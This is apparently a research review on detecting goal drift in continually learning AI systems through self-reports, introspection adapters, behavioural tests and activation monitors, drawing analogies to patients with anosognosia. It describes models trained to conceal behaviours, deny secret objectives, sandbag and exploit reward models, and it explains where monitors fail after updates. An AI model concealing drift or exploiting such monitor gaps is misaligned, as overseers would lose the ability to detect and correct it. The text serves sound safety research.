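Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself comes mainly from text about earlier AI systems, and hardly at all from its own training on millions of difficult tasks. If he is right, a model's self-description is out of date from the start and describes the model's predecessors, unlike a patient's old self-description, which was once true of the patient.

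A system that does not know its own version also cannot answer "have your goals changed?", because it cannot compare itself with the previous version. Developers can compare the two versions' answers to other questions, but this helps only if those answers come from each version's own dispositions.

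## Training models to report how they have changed

Developers can keep both the old and new versions of a model, and the difference between their weights contains everything that training changed. But that difference is a list of millions or billions of numbers, which nobody can read directly. Since 2025, several groups have tried to train models to describe the difference in words.

### Turning a weight difference into a sentence

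In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with an artificial case. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a small model. Each copy talked like a fan of one topic, such as basketball, when the prompt began with a secret code, and otherwise behaved like an ordinary assistant. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the copies, to make the copy answer the question "What topic have you been trained on?"

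They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the copies and tested it on the other 100. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers to the same question from copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

The adapter worked only for the kind of change it had been trained on. A second adapter, trained to name the headline behind a set of news stories, also did well at its own task, but each adapter was almost useless on the other's models. Adapters trained to report the secret code instead of the topic failed on all 100 test copies, for each of five base models. Goel and colleagues suspect that reporting the code is a harder problem, just as finding the password that makes a program print something is harder than seeing what it can print. For monitoring, this means that a model's report might reveal a hidden habit but not when to expect it.

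*Introspection Adapters*, by Keshav Shenoy, Li Yang and colleagues, extends the approach to larger models and many kinds of behaviour. An introspection adapter is a single adapter that makes differently fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. The researchers built theirs as follows:

1. Start from one base model, in most of the experiments Llama 3.3 70B.
2. Make hundreds of fine-tuned copies, each with a known behaviour. To make a copy that plays down fire risks, for example, they instructed the base model to do so, kept the answers that complied, and fine-tuned a copy on those answers without the instruction.
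3. Pair each copy with general questions, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics, and with a correct answer, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm".
4. Freeze the copies and train one shared adapter to make the correct answers more likely.

The fourth step minimises the loss

L(A) = −E[ log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A) ]

where M is the base model, Δᵢ is the weight change that gave copy i its behaviour, A is the adapter, x is the question and y is the correct description. The adapter is the same for every copy and the questions are much alike, so it can reduce the loss only by making the answer depend on Δᵢ.

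The researchers then generated reports from copies they had held back, had another model score the reports for accuracy, and trained the adapter to prefer the accurate ones. They did this to reduce invented behaviours in the reports.

### Audits of models that hide their behaviour

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had given concerning behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and had then trained not to confess. A language model acting as an investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examined a model's internal activity. Ten guesses is generous, and a lead of six percentage points is modest. But the adapter also produced at least one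 correct description for 50 of the 56 models when the researchers simply asked questions.

These models had learned to deny their behaviour, so part of the adapter's success comes from overcoming concealment. It also seems to help when models are unaware of how they behave. In tests, Qwen3 models that had not been trained to deny their behaviour described it correctly less than 10% of the time without an adapter, whatever their size. With one, the rate ranged from 38% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest.

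Even a very small adapter attached to a single layer kept about 69% of the full version's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information is already available inside the model and that the adapter mostly helps the model report it. They do not claim that this is introspection in the strict sense of privileged access.

The result most relevant to motives comes from a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this. The model had 52 habits, all serving the goal of getting high scores. Across 100 questions, it admitted two of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never stated the goal. The adapter had been trained to name one behaviour per model, so it may have lacked training in finding what several behaviours have in common. For now, developers would learn about some of the new habits but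 would have to infer the goal themselves, as a doctor does from a relative's description.

### Reports of changes that never happened

A model with the adapter attached tends to report one of the behaviours the adapter was trained to describe, even when the model has none of them. Shenoy and colleagues call this high rate of false reports a limitation, and it was especially high when they attached the adapter to the original base model.

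The researchers also tested sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a task. With the adapter attached, two models that sandbagged claimed to do so in 33.0% of their answers, and similar models that did not sandbag claimed it in 15.8%. If one model in ten were sandbagging, a single such claim would raise the probability that a model was sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%. Asking many times helps only if the developer knows how often a harmless model makes the claim, and the researchers had no harmless model of this size to use as a control.

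The adapter's reports also depend on its training examples, as well as the model being examined. When the researchers included in its training models with harmless roles, such as a safety-minded medical expert, the adapter's average rate of correct reports on misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm.

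Results varied even more in an independent test. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) applied an introspection adapter to eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. The share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the behaviour and on how the model had been fine-tuned. Where the adapter failed, more than 95% of the model's reports described behaviours it did not have, rather than stating that it had noticed nothing.

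A model can invent alarming confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes one from a control model that had learned from a harmless "teacher" model and had no implanted quirk. It claimed specific goals, such as maximising user engagement and collecting data, and the details depended largely on how the question was worded. The model confabulated a change that had not happened, which is the opposite of the patients' error of denying real changes. A developer who acted on every confession might retrain or withdraw systems that had nothing wrong with them.

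Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model instead. They measure the average difference between the model's internal activity on its own fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, and treat it as a trace of what the model has learned. They then train the adapter to keep this trace active while the model answers questions about itself. This gave some correct reports for all seven hidden behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented reports. Reports also appeared only once the model had acquired the behaviour, and sometimes mentioned broad misalignment that was not obvious from the data, so the adapter did more than summarise the data.

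However, the example answers used to train this adapter begin with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is", which presuppose that there is something to find. That is reasonable when an auditor already suspects a problem, but a monitor must also be able to report that nothing has changed.

### Adapters for a model that goes on changing

An adapter is trained on fixed copies of a model. Under continual learning, the model it is attached to would keep drifting from those copies, and the adapter might become less accurate without any warning.

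Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that a standard adapter quickly memorised the models it was trained on, and that its accuracy on AuditBench then declined slightly as training continued. The adapter also did worse on models fine-tuned for longer or at a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), even when the tasks were the same. A system that learns in use will differ in these ways from the copies used to train the adapter, because nobody fixes in advance how much it will learn from each experience.

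Their remedy is to create extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The blended model tends to show something of both behaviours, so the adapter learns to describe both. Averaging costs far less than fine-tuning a new model, and it raised the rate of correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. It also reduced the loss of accuracy on models trained in unfamiliar ways. But every test model was still one round of fine-tuning away from the base, whereas a system in use might go through thousands of updates.

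Developers could instead train a new adapter on the current version from time to time, but if that version had already drifted, the adapter would be less likely to reveal the drift. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether adapters can report behaviour that was present before their training began, using two behaviours. When a model acquired the behaviour after the adapter's training, it reported it 22% or 26% of the time. When the behaviour was already in the base model, the rate was only 8% or 10%, though it was zero without any adapter. This may be because the adapter treats whatever all its training copies share as normal. Keeping the original model as the reference point would be safer, though each update moves the current version further from it.

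Kutsyk and Zieliński's method avoids the problem of generalising from other models. Training takes at most 200 steps, so a developer could perhaps repeat it after each update, but it requires the data that changed the model. For a system that learns from everything it does, that data is a mixture of many conversations, and its average difference from ordinary prompts may not correspond to anything specific.

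### Side effects that nobody implanted

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a behaviour, implanted it and asked the model to describe it. For monitoring, a better test is to ask about changes that nobody planned. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published, many of them made for purposes unrelated to safety.

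The team gave 1,523 harmful requests to each fine-tuned model and its original. The requests covered 13 categories, including cyberattacks, fraud and hate speech. Another language model scored how far each answer complied, from 1 to 5. The team then compared the two models' average scores in each category to see whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither. They trained adapters to report this shift in answer to questions about one category at a time.

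They held back some models, and four of the 13 categories, for testing. The table gives the percentage of answers that stated the right direction: safer, unchanged or riskier. The "probe" is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model processes the same question.

| Test | Plain question, no adapter | Always the commonest label | Probe | Standard adapter | Yoshida's adapter |
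|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, new models | 12.9 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Gemma, new models | 29.4 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen, new models and categories | 22.3 | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemma, new models and categories | 31.8 | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

The best adapter's accuracy of 72.6% on new Qwen models is only eight percentage points higher than the figure in the second column. The most common label was apparently "unchanged", because its share stayed the same when the researchers split "safer" and "riskier" into slight and substantial shifts. So a monitor that always answered "unchanged" would be right 64.6% of the time without ever detecting a change. The adapter keeps the same advantage when the categories are new as well, but on Gemma the advantage shrinks to less than one point. The tests are also small, because the researchers reserved only about a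 tenth of the models for testing, or around 20 across both families.

Plain questioning did worse than choosing one of the three labels at random, which would be right a third of the time. Either the models strongly favored labels that seldom applied, or many of their answers fitted none of the labels. Emergently misaligned models assessed themselves much more accurately without being trained to do so, probably because they had changed far more and were asked less specific questions.

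Yoshida and colleagues also report macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On new Qwen models, always giving the most common label scores 26.2, their adapter scores 57.9, and the probe, a simple classifier, scores higher still at 61.4. Macro-F1 is arguably the better measure here, since a monitor's purpose is to catch the rarer cases in which something has changed.

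The probe can compete because both methods depend on traces that fine-tuning leaves in the model's internal activity. A classifier can learn to read these traces without the model having to report anything, so a correct answer from the adapter is not evidence of self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues similarly point out that a model's internal states determine its answer when it judges whether a text is positive or negative, but that this does not make the answer introspective. Yoshida and colleagues accept that classification alone gives no clear practical reason to prefer an adapter to a probe.

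Unlike a probe, the adapter helps a model describe how its behaviour has changed. In all six comparisons, models with an adapter gave better written accounts of the change than models without one. A probe can test only for changes its makers thought of, but a description might mention others. So far, though, the descriptions have been about compliance with harmful requests, which the researchers already had in mind.

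Yoshida's adapter receives the original model's contribution and the change made by fine-tuning as two separate inputs, which makes it a little like the comparator in the model of human self-awareness. When the researchers added the two together before passing them on, the score on the hardest Qwen test, with five labels, fell from 32.5 to 17.5. But the two can be separated only because the people who published these models had stored their fine-tuning as an add-on. A system that rewrites all its weights as it learns has no such add-on, so its developers would have to recover the change by running a saved copy of the original alongside it.

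### Explanations that follow behaviour

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (June 2026) reported a more encouraging result about the worry that a trained self-description will go out of date. They taught models to explain what had influenced particular answers. In one task, the model answers a multiple-choice question that contains a hint such as "Hint: A", and must then say how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers find out how the answer actually changes by removing the hint and running the model again.

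They collected these explanations once, from the original model M₀, and trained the model M on them while also holding its behaviour near the original's. The training minimises

L(M) = E[ −log p_M(e | q) ] + λ · E[ KL( p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x) ) ]

The first term rewards M for giving the original model's explanation e in reply to the question q. The second penalizes M more as its probabilities for the ordinary answers y to inputs x move away from the original model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

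The penalty does not fully prevent training from changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the model is trained to explain that its answer would change to B without the hint. After training, the model may answer B in both cases. The explanation it was taught to give is then false, because removing the hint would no longer change its answer.

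On new examples where the two explanations conflicted, the model gave the one that matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about judging people's conduct in Reddit posts and 63% in one about refusing requests. The model had never seen an explanation based on its current behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

Without the penalty (λ = 0), the effect reversed. Training moved the model's behaviour further from the original's and left it with explanations that described the original model better than the current one.

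A plausible reason is that the model can learn the task either by memorising what the original would have done or by using whatever produces its own answers. While the model's behaviour stays close to the original's, the second method nearly always gives the explanation that training rewards, but it begins to fail once the behaviour has moved far enough away.

In one experiment that supports this, Guo and colleagues rewrote the explanations at every step so that a chosen share of them matched the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when the share was 70% or more, and explanations became poor at 60% or less. Explanations from a different model, Llama, also produced coupling in Qwen, though Qwen's explanations were less accurate overall. But changing the learning rate gave results that do not fit the researchers' account, which they describe as incomplete.

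They also examined the model's internal activity, using two questions with the same hint. Removing the hint changed the model's answer to only one of them. They copied the activity from one question into the other at a single layer and word position, then measured how far this moved the model's answer and how far it moved its explanation. Across positions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the coupled model and 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. So much of the same activity drives both the coupled model's behaviour and its explanation of that behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues found a weaker overlap of this kind in models that reported their preferences accurately.

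The current model might simply have become easier to predict. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model, as an outside observer, on the current model's behaviour and explanations. The copy predicted the current model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, while the current model predicted its own correctly about 88% of the time.

The experiments most relevant to continual learning added other training at the same time. One added empathetic dialogue, which tends to make models agree with users too readily. The models' explanations changed along with their behaviour, even though nobody supplied explanations of the resulting changes. The same happened with ordinary chat records, general web text and examples of blunt refusals. Guo and colleagues suggest that this could be a way to monitor side effects throughout training with little extra effort.

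Explanation training would support only a particular kind of monitoring. Each model learned to explain one type of influence, and the question always named it, but a developer looking for unknown drift does not know what to name. Explanation training also ran alongside the other training in every case, so the experiments do not show whether explanations would stay accurate if explanation training stopped and the system went on learning. Coupling also depends on keeping the explanations mostly true of the model. A sudden large change in behaviour, which developers would most want to hear about, could make most of them false. The developers would then need to collect new explanations by testing the model's behaviour, which would reveal the change anyway.

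A model's answers can still be evidence after this kind of training, because developers can check any of them by removing the hint and seeing what the model does. They have no comparable check for an answer about what a system wants.

### Training for honest admission

Another group of methods trains models to admit what they already know. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning, in which GPT-4.1 learned from 770 short examples. In each example, the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been correct.

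The researchers then gave it long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights regardless of price, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective, while the fine-tuned version nearly always admitted it and revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. When the fine-tuned version had no secret objective, it falsely confessed to one at most 1% of the time.

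This is a large effect, but the model could read its objective in its instructions. Li and colleagues point out that objectives acquired in training may behave differently, and that the method needs a model that can already put its objective into words. In one experiment, they used questions that the model consistently got wrong while apparently believing its answers. The benefit mostly disappeared when they trained the model to call those answers false, which they were, and much of it returned when they trained the model to call them true, as it believed. The model therefore learned to say what it believed, which helps only if its beliefs about itself are right. Such training wouldn't help a patient with bvFTD who sincerely describes his former self, because he already says what he believes.

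Some of the effect may also come from disobedience, since confessing meant breaking an instruction to keep quiet. After the training, the model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers doubt that disobedience is the main cause, but acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate it from honesty.

OpenAI's "confessions" work on a similar principle. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes them, the model gives its answer and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. The model therefore loses no reward by admitting a fault, and in tests the method missed little of the misbehaviour. But rewarding honesty requires someone to judge what the honest answer is. If a system's goals have shifted in a way that neither it nor the judge has detected,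 a confession of good behaviour will earn the reward, and the training will reinforce a false report.

Confession training and self-report fine-tuning both adjust the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, so training a model to report its behaviour could change that behaviour. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting an honest "personality" into an adapter that is switched off during normal use, and introspection adapters have the same advantage. However, a separate adapter does not update as the model learns, so its developers have to keep testing it on models whose changes they already know.

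## How far the comparison between patients and AI systems holds

Several researchers have compared language models with neurological patients, but nobody seems to have published the comparison for changed motives. The inference from patients who don't notice a change in their desires to AI systems that don't notice a change in their goals is therefore an argument rather than a finding, and parts of it could be wrong even if others are right.

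### Comparisons in print

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) report the closest parallel in *Anosognosia in LLMs*. They studied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and can make its answers worse. They cut four models from 16 bits per weight to 8 or 4, then asked each one whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had. The 8-bit versions answered much as the 16-bit ones did, and the 4-bit versions showed no consistent pattern. Yet a simple classifier could tell the three versions apart almost perfectly from the models' internal activity, so that activity contained information that was missing from their answers.

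Because some paralysed patients regain awareness of their paralysis when they see themselves on video, the researchers also showed the models their own writing. This did not help, probably because the writing contained so little evidence of which version had written it. A classifier that read it identified the version just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. An adapter trained to report the number of bits succeeded every time, but only for the quantization method used in its training. With other methods, the 8-bit models always answered "16-bit".

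Izawa and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited because patients lose monitoring circuits that used to work, whereas language models probably never developed any. Their test is also further from anosognosia than the paper's title suggests. A patient who denies being paralysed is wrong about what their own arm can do, but asking a model about bits per weight is more like asking a person about the state of their synapses, which even a healthy person couldn't describe.

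Two other works compare the explanations that models and patients give. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites patients who sincerely give false reasons for their behaviour, and argues that a system optimised for plausible text will produce plausible explanations whether or not it has access to the real causes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) likens models' written reasoning to the stories that split-brain patients tell. It also suggests having a model predict where its reasoning is heading and compare the prediction with its eventual decision, which would be an artificial version of the comparator. Both works support the narrow point that fluency is not evidence that an explanation is true. Neither discusses whether a system can tell that its goals have changed.

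### The comparison point by point

| Point | Patients | Language models | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the report | The brain that changed | The weights that changed | Supports it |
| Outdated self-descriptions | Typical of bvFTD | Present in some models | Supports it |
| Fluent false reasons | Split-brain patients | Models whose text researchers had altered | Supports it |
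| Outside observers | Relatives report far more change in bvFTD | An analyst with the model's record predicted its behaviour better than the model did | Supports it |
| Damage to self-monitoring | Often part of the same disease | No known equivalent | Weakens it |
| Accurate reports after a change | Some patients | Many models, after large changes | Weakens it |
| Origin of the self-description | The person's own life | Other people's text and the developer's training | Mixed |
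| Copy from before the change | None | Exact | Makes outside checks easier |

The argument assumes that a learning system's goals can drift, but developers might be able to prevent this. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moved models towards the "Dark Triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Ordinary fine-tuning moved them the most, though only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. When training also penalised departures from the original model's outputs, there was virtually no drift. If that held for a system in daily use, there would be little to monitor. However, the study measured the traits by asking models which statements they would make. Its evidence that nothing had drifted was therefore a kind of self-report, a weakness it shares with most studies of personality after brain stimulation.

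The most serious objection to the comparison is that the strongest human evidence comes from bvFTD, which destroys tissue in regions that probably serve both motivation and self-monitoring. Fine-tuning destroys nothing, and there is no reason to expect it to single out whatever a model uses to describe itself. Dopamine drugs and brain stimulation are better parallels because they alter signals and leave most of the tissue intact, but the evidence that they cause a loss of insight is much weaker. Many patients on dopamine drugs can say that they gamble more, even if they see nothing wrong with it, and the difference between patients and relatives in the Oslo study was small enough to be due to chance. Evidence from the patients who most resemble a retrained model therefore suggests a partial loss of insight rather than the near-total loss seen in bvFTD.

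Still, a self-description can become outdated without any damage if nothing updates it. Language models may be especially prone to this because developers can train self-descriptions into them. According to *Consciousness Cluster*, Claude Opus 4.6 states that it may be conscious, which reflects a line in the constitution Anthropic used to train it. Such a description could survive a change in the model's goals simply because the later training didn't alter it. A developer can also correct the description, but a model that has learned to recite the corrected version still isn't reporting on itself.

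Some patients keep their insight, and some altered models describe themselves correctly, so self-reports do not always fail. The remaining question is how often a changed system reports the change, and how often an unchanged system reports a change that did not happen.

### If the AI is brain-like

In a language model, the same training adjusts the weights that determine both how the model behaves and how it describes itself. That may be why many models trained on bad advice also call themselves misaligned. In the brain-like AI that Byrnes describes, reward would change what the system wants, but its learned picture of itself would change only as it gathered evidence about its own behaviour. Such a system could therefore want something new well before it described itself as wanting it.

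Suppose a household robot receives a little extra reward whenever someone thanks it. Over several months it comes to prefer chores that people notice, such as laying the table, to ones they don't, such as cleaning the drains. It still does a lot of housework, so it has plenty of evidence for its belief that it keeps the house in order. If someone asked about its goals, it would sincerely give the same answer as before.

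Patients on dopamine drugs are more like this robot than like a language model, because the drugs act on reward signals and not directly on what patients believe about themselves. The human evidence would therefore be more relevant to AI systems built like the robot. No experiment has tested this parallel. The nearest evidence is a finding by Weckauff and colleagues that harmful conduct and self-description lie in separate directions of activity, but this evidence is weak for the reasons given earlier.

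A brain-like AI system would be easier to monitor than a patient in one respect, because its engineers could record every reward signal and how highly the system valued each situation without asking it anything. The values would be hard to interpret, because they would attach to concepts the system had formed for itself. Developers could compare earlier and later versions only if they regularly saved copies. As *learning new facts can change llm behaviour* points out, current safety practice depends on aligning one fixed version and knowing that it cannot drift far in use.

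### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has made a system's goals drift, and that undrifted systems always describe themselves as aligned, while half of drifted systems do. The one-half figure comes from Weckauff and colleagues, whose harmful models called themselves aligned in three of six cases.

Imagine 1,000 such systems. Of the 100 that have drifted, 50 say that they are aligned, and so do all 900 that have not. A clean report therefore comes from a drifted system in 50 cases out of 950:

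P(drift | clean report) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.053

The system's report that it has not drifted lowers the probability of drift only from 10% to about 5%. An admission establishes that the system has drifted, because only drifted systems make one.

An admission proves drift only if undrifted systems never call themselves misaligned. If 100 of 1,000 systems have drifted and 50 of those admit it, a false alarm rate of 1% among the other 900 means that 50 of 59 admissions, or 85%, come from drifted systems. At a rate of 10%, only 36% do. The value of a clean report depends mainly on how many drifted systems admit to drift. If nine in ten describe themselves as aligned, which is possible when the drift is slight, a clean report lowers the probability of drift only from 10% to 9%.

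The three models in question chose the aligned description in every trial. Asking such a model again produces the same answer for the same reason, so the suspicion stays at 5%. If each answer were instead an independent coin toss, five clean reports would reduce the suspicion to about 0.3%.

The risk of undetected drift grows with repeated updates. Suppose each update carries a 1% chance of lasting drift, and half of these drifts never show up in self-reports. After 20 updates with no reported drift, the chance that the system has drifted is still nearly 10%, compared with about 18% if no one had asked. At the rate Cursor updates Composer, 20 updates take about four days.

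### Comparing a system with its earlier answers

Doctors rarely have a questionnaire that the patient filled in before falling ill, but developers can ask every version of a system the same questions. Comparing the answers reveals some changes that a single answer would not show. Even the three harmful models that always called themselves aligned rated themselves at least 0.24 higher than the original model did, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is worse. Flagging every rise of at least 0.2 would have caught all six harmful models.

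Nobody knows how often harmless updates would set off the alarm. If it caught 90% of drifted systems and also went off for 10% of undrifted ones, silence would lower the estimated probability of drift from 10% to about 1%, a much larger drop than a single clean report provides. But half of all alarms would be false, so developers would need a second method to identify the real ones.

If a rating rises by 0.02 with each update, comparing each version with the previous one won't set off an alarm, even though the rating has risen by 0.2 after ten updates. Comparing each version with the original catches this gradual rise, but harmless changes also accumulate and may eventually set off the alarm on their own.

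An update can also change how readily a model reports problems. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) planted contradictions in long documents and divided each document among several copies of a model. Across five successive Anthropic configurations, the share of contradictions missed fell from 94% to 74%, while false alarms on clean documents rose from 1% to 9%. The study attributes both trends to a lower threshold for reporting problems rather than better detection of contradictions. The models were checking documents rather than themselves, but if self-assessment has a similar threshold, a higher rating might mean only that the new version reports problems more readily.

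If a system's self-description is completely outdated, comparing its answers across updates cannot show that its motives have changed. It gives the same answer after every update, just as an unchanged system would.

### Tests and judges that stay the same

Kaplan shows how a fixed behavioural test can reveal changes in a model, as a relative can for a patient. He wrote 30 questions about whether a model would decline resources it did not need and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. Each version of the model answered every wording twice. The difference between its two sets of answers shows how much of an apparent change between versions is noise.

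The test could detect a shift of about three percentage points in a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer about resources. In models whose answers varied more, the smallest shift it could detect was between 6.5 and 11 points. Slow drift can therefore go undetected from one update to the next, as it can with self-ratings, so evaluators need to compare each version with a fixed starting point.

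The result also depends on what the test covers. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the overall score barely moved, although the score for declining resources dropped by about 18 points. Settings matter even more. When three quarters of the medical advice in training was harmful, the score for declining resources fell by about one point with reasoning on and by 30 points with it off.

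New test questions do not solve the problem of coverage. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios resembling each of their evaluations, then measured how other models behaved in them. The results correlated with behaviour in the original evaluations at only 0.14 on average. If the questions are fixed instead, a system that learns in use may come across them and learn the answers. Kaplan's judges rated his questions six out of seven for how much they looked like a test.

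The answers also need a judge that does not change. Kaplan argues that the judge need not be more capable than the system it judges. If the same judge rates every version, its errors mostly cancel out when the versions are compared, except where it cannot detect any part of a change. A frozen copy of the system from before it began learning could be the judge, because it would not change and its own responses would show what the original would have done.

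However, a frozen copy shares the original's blind spots and grows more out of date as the system learns. It may mistake a justified change of mind for drift, just as one wife's account of her husband's recovery was influenced by her preference for the "docile" man she had nursed. Byrnes also worries that the later system might trick the copy, a risk that grows as the gap in ability widens.

Updating the judge along with the system would be worse. Weckauff and colleagues had their misaligned models rate one another's answers, and the models underestimated the harm in the harmful answers. The models may only tend to give middling scores, but a judge that has learned from the same experiences as the system could plausibly come to rate the same conduct as normal. Families may similarly get used to a relative's behavior when it changes over years.

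### Reading internal activity

Readings of a model's internal activity do not depend on what the model says. The best-known method uses persona vectors, which Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain as follows. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to show its opposite. They record the average internal activity in each case and subtract one from the other:

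v = h₊ − h₋

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activity. To monitor an update, researchers give the old and new versions the same neutral prompts and measure how far the average activity has moved along v.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits in a model during finetuning, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded its movement along the direction for each trait. A statistical model, fitted on other training runs, then predicted how often the model being trained would give misaligned answers. Across 468 saved versions from training on data the monitor had not seen, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. A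 monitor that used a single "evil" vector missed 3.7% and raised false alarms on 25.5%.

The next table applies these rates to the same 10% suspicion. The first two rows use the assumed rates from the examples above.

| Method | Drifted systems missed | False alarms | Chance of drift if no alarm | Chance of drift if alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question about alignment | 50% | 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
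| Comparison with earlier self-ratings | 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
| "Evil" vector alone | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Seven traits together | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 85% |

On these figures, the seven-trait monitor is a far better way to rule out danger than asking the model. But the figures hold only under conditions like those in which the researchers fitted the monitor. When they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous versions. It missed every dangerous version of a larger Qwen model until they refitted it. It also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and refitting did not make it reliable again. A doctor who first meets a patient after the illness has begun has the same problem.

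The monitor also gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same point in 16 and afterwards in four. Its main advantage over a behavioural test is that each check takes little work once the monitor has been fitted, although fitting it takes a lot.

Kaplan found another weakness using the same group's code. Training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful advice, even though the correct advice did not make the model more self-interested. A reading can therefore show that a model has changed without showing that the change is bad. Developers need to train a second copy on harmless data for comparison, which is hard when the training data come from that day's conversations with users.

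Updating a model can also make the tools that monitor its internal activity less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple classifiers to detect features such as harmful requests or personal data in a model's activity, then updated the model without retraining the classifiers. Quantization caused a large loss of accuracy in about 2% of cases, and fine-tuning in 43% to 54%. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that classifiers' performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps.

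Persona vectors seem to last longer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took vectors from a model that had completed less than 1% of its initial training, added them to the activity of the finished model, and found that they still brought out the intended traits. The two results are compatible, because steering a model toward a trait requires a less accurate vector than measuring the trait does. Some of the early vectors only roughly matched the direction of the final ones, which was apparently enough to influence the model but might not be enough to detect a small change.

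Classifiers that degrade when a model is updated can be repaired. Duan restored every one that needed it by realigning the new version's activity with the old version's, without new labelled examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reduced the loss of performance in a small Qwen model by measuring activity relative to fixed reference points. But both studies mostly monitored prompt content, such as a dangerous request. If developers used the same kind of realignment on a monitor of the model's own dispositions, it might remove signs of real drift in those dispositions along with the mismatch between versions.

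Readings could also help before any drift occurs. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors and found that dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose most in models trained on false answers, with larger increases when the answers were more wrong. The same three traits were already visible when the original model merely read the training data. A developer could therefore screen a day's conversations before training a system on them.

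*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that a model's internal state can move away from its usual assistant character during some ordinary conversations, so developers who want to detect a change in the weights should take readings on fixed prompts in new conversations. They should also be wary of tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares one such tool to the speaking half of a split-brain patient, because the tool is a language model interpreting activity it did not produce, and its account could be as fluent and as wrong as a self-report.

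### Users' reports

Users are the most obvious counterpart of relatives because they see a system in far more situations than any test covers. But relatives live with one patient for years, while each user sees only a few of the system's conversations. Companies also often update a model without changing its name, so users cannot tell when a change occurred. Knowing this helped some relatives recognise the effects of brain stimulation. Outsiders can detect changes better by repeating the same test. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

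A more basic problem arises when the system learns from its users' reactions, as Composer does. Drift towards whatever pleases users will produce few complaints, because their approval caused it. Some relatives of patients with brain stimulation likewise welcomed the change and took it for the patient's real personality. Users' expectations may also drift along with a system as they get used to it.

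### What self-report is still good for

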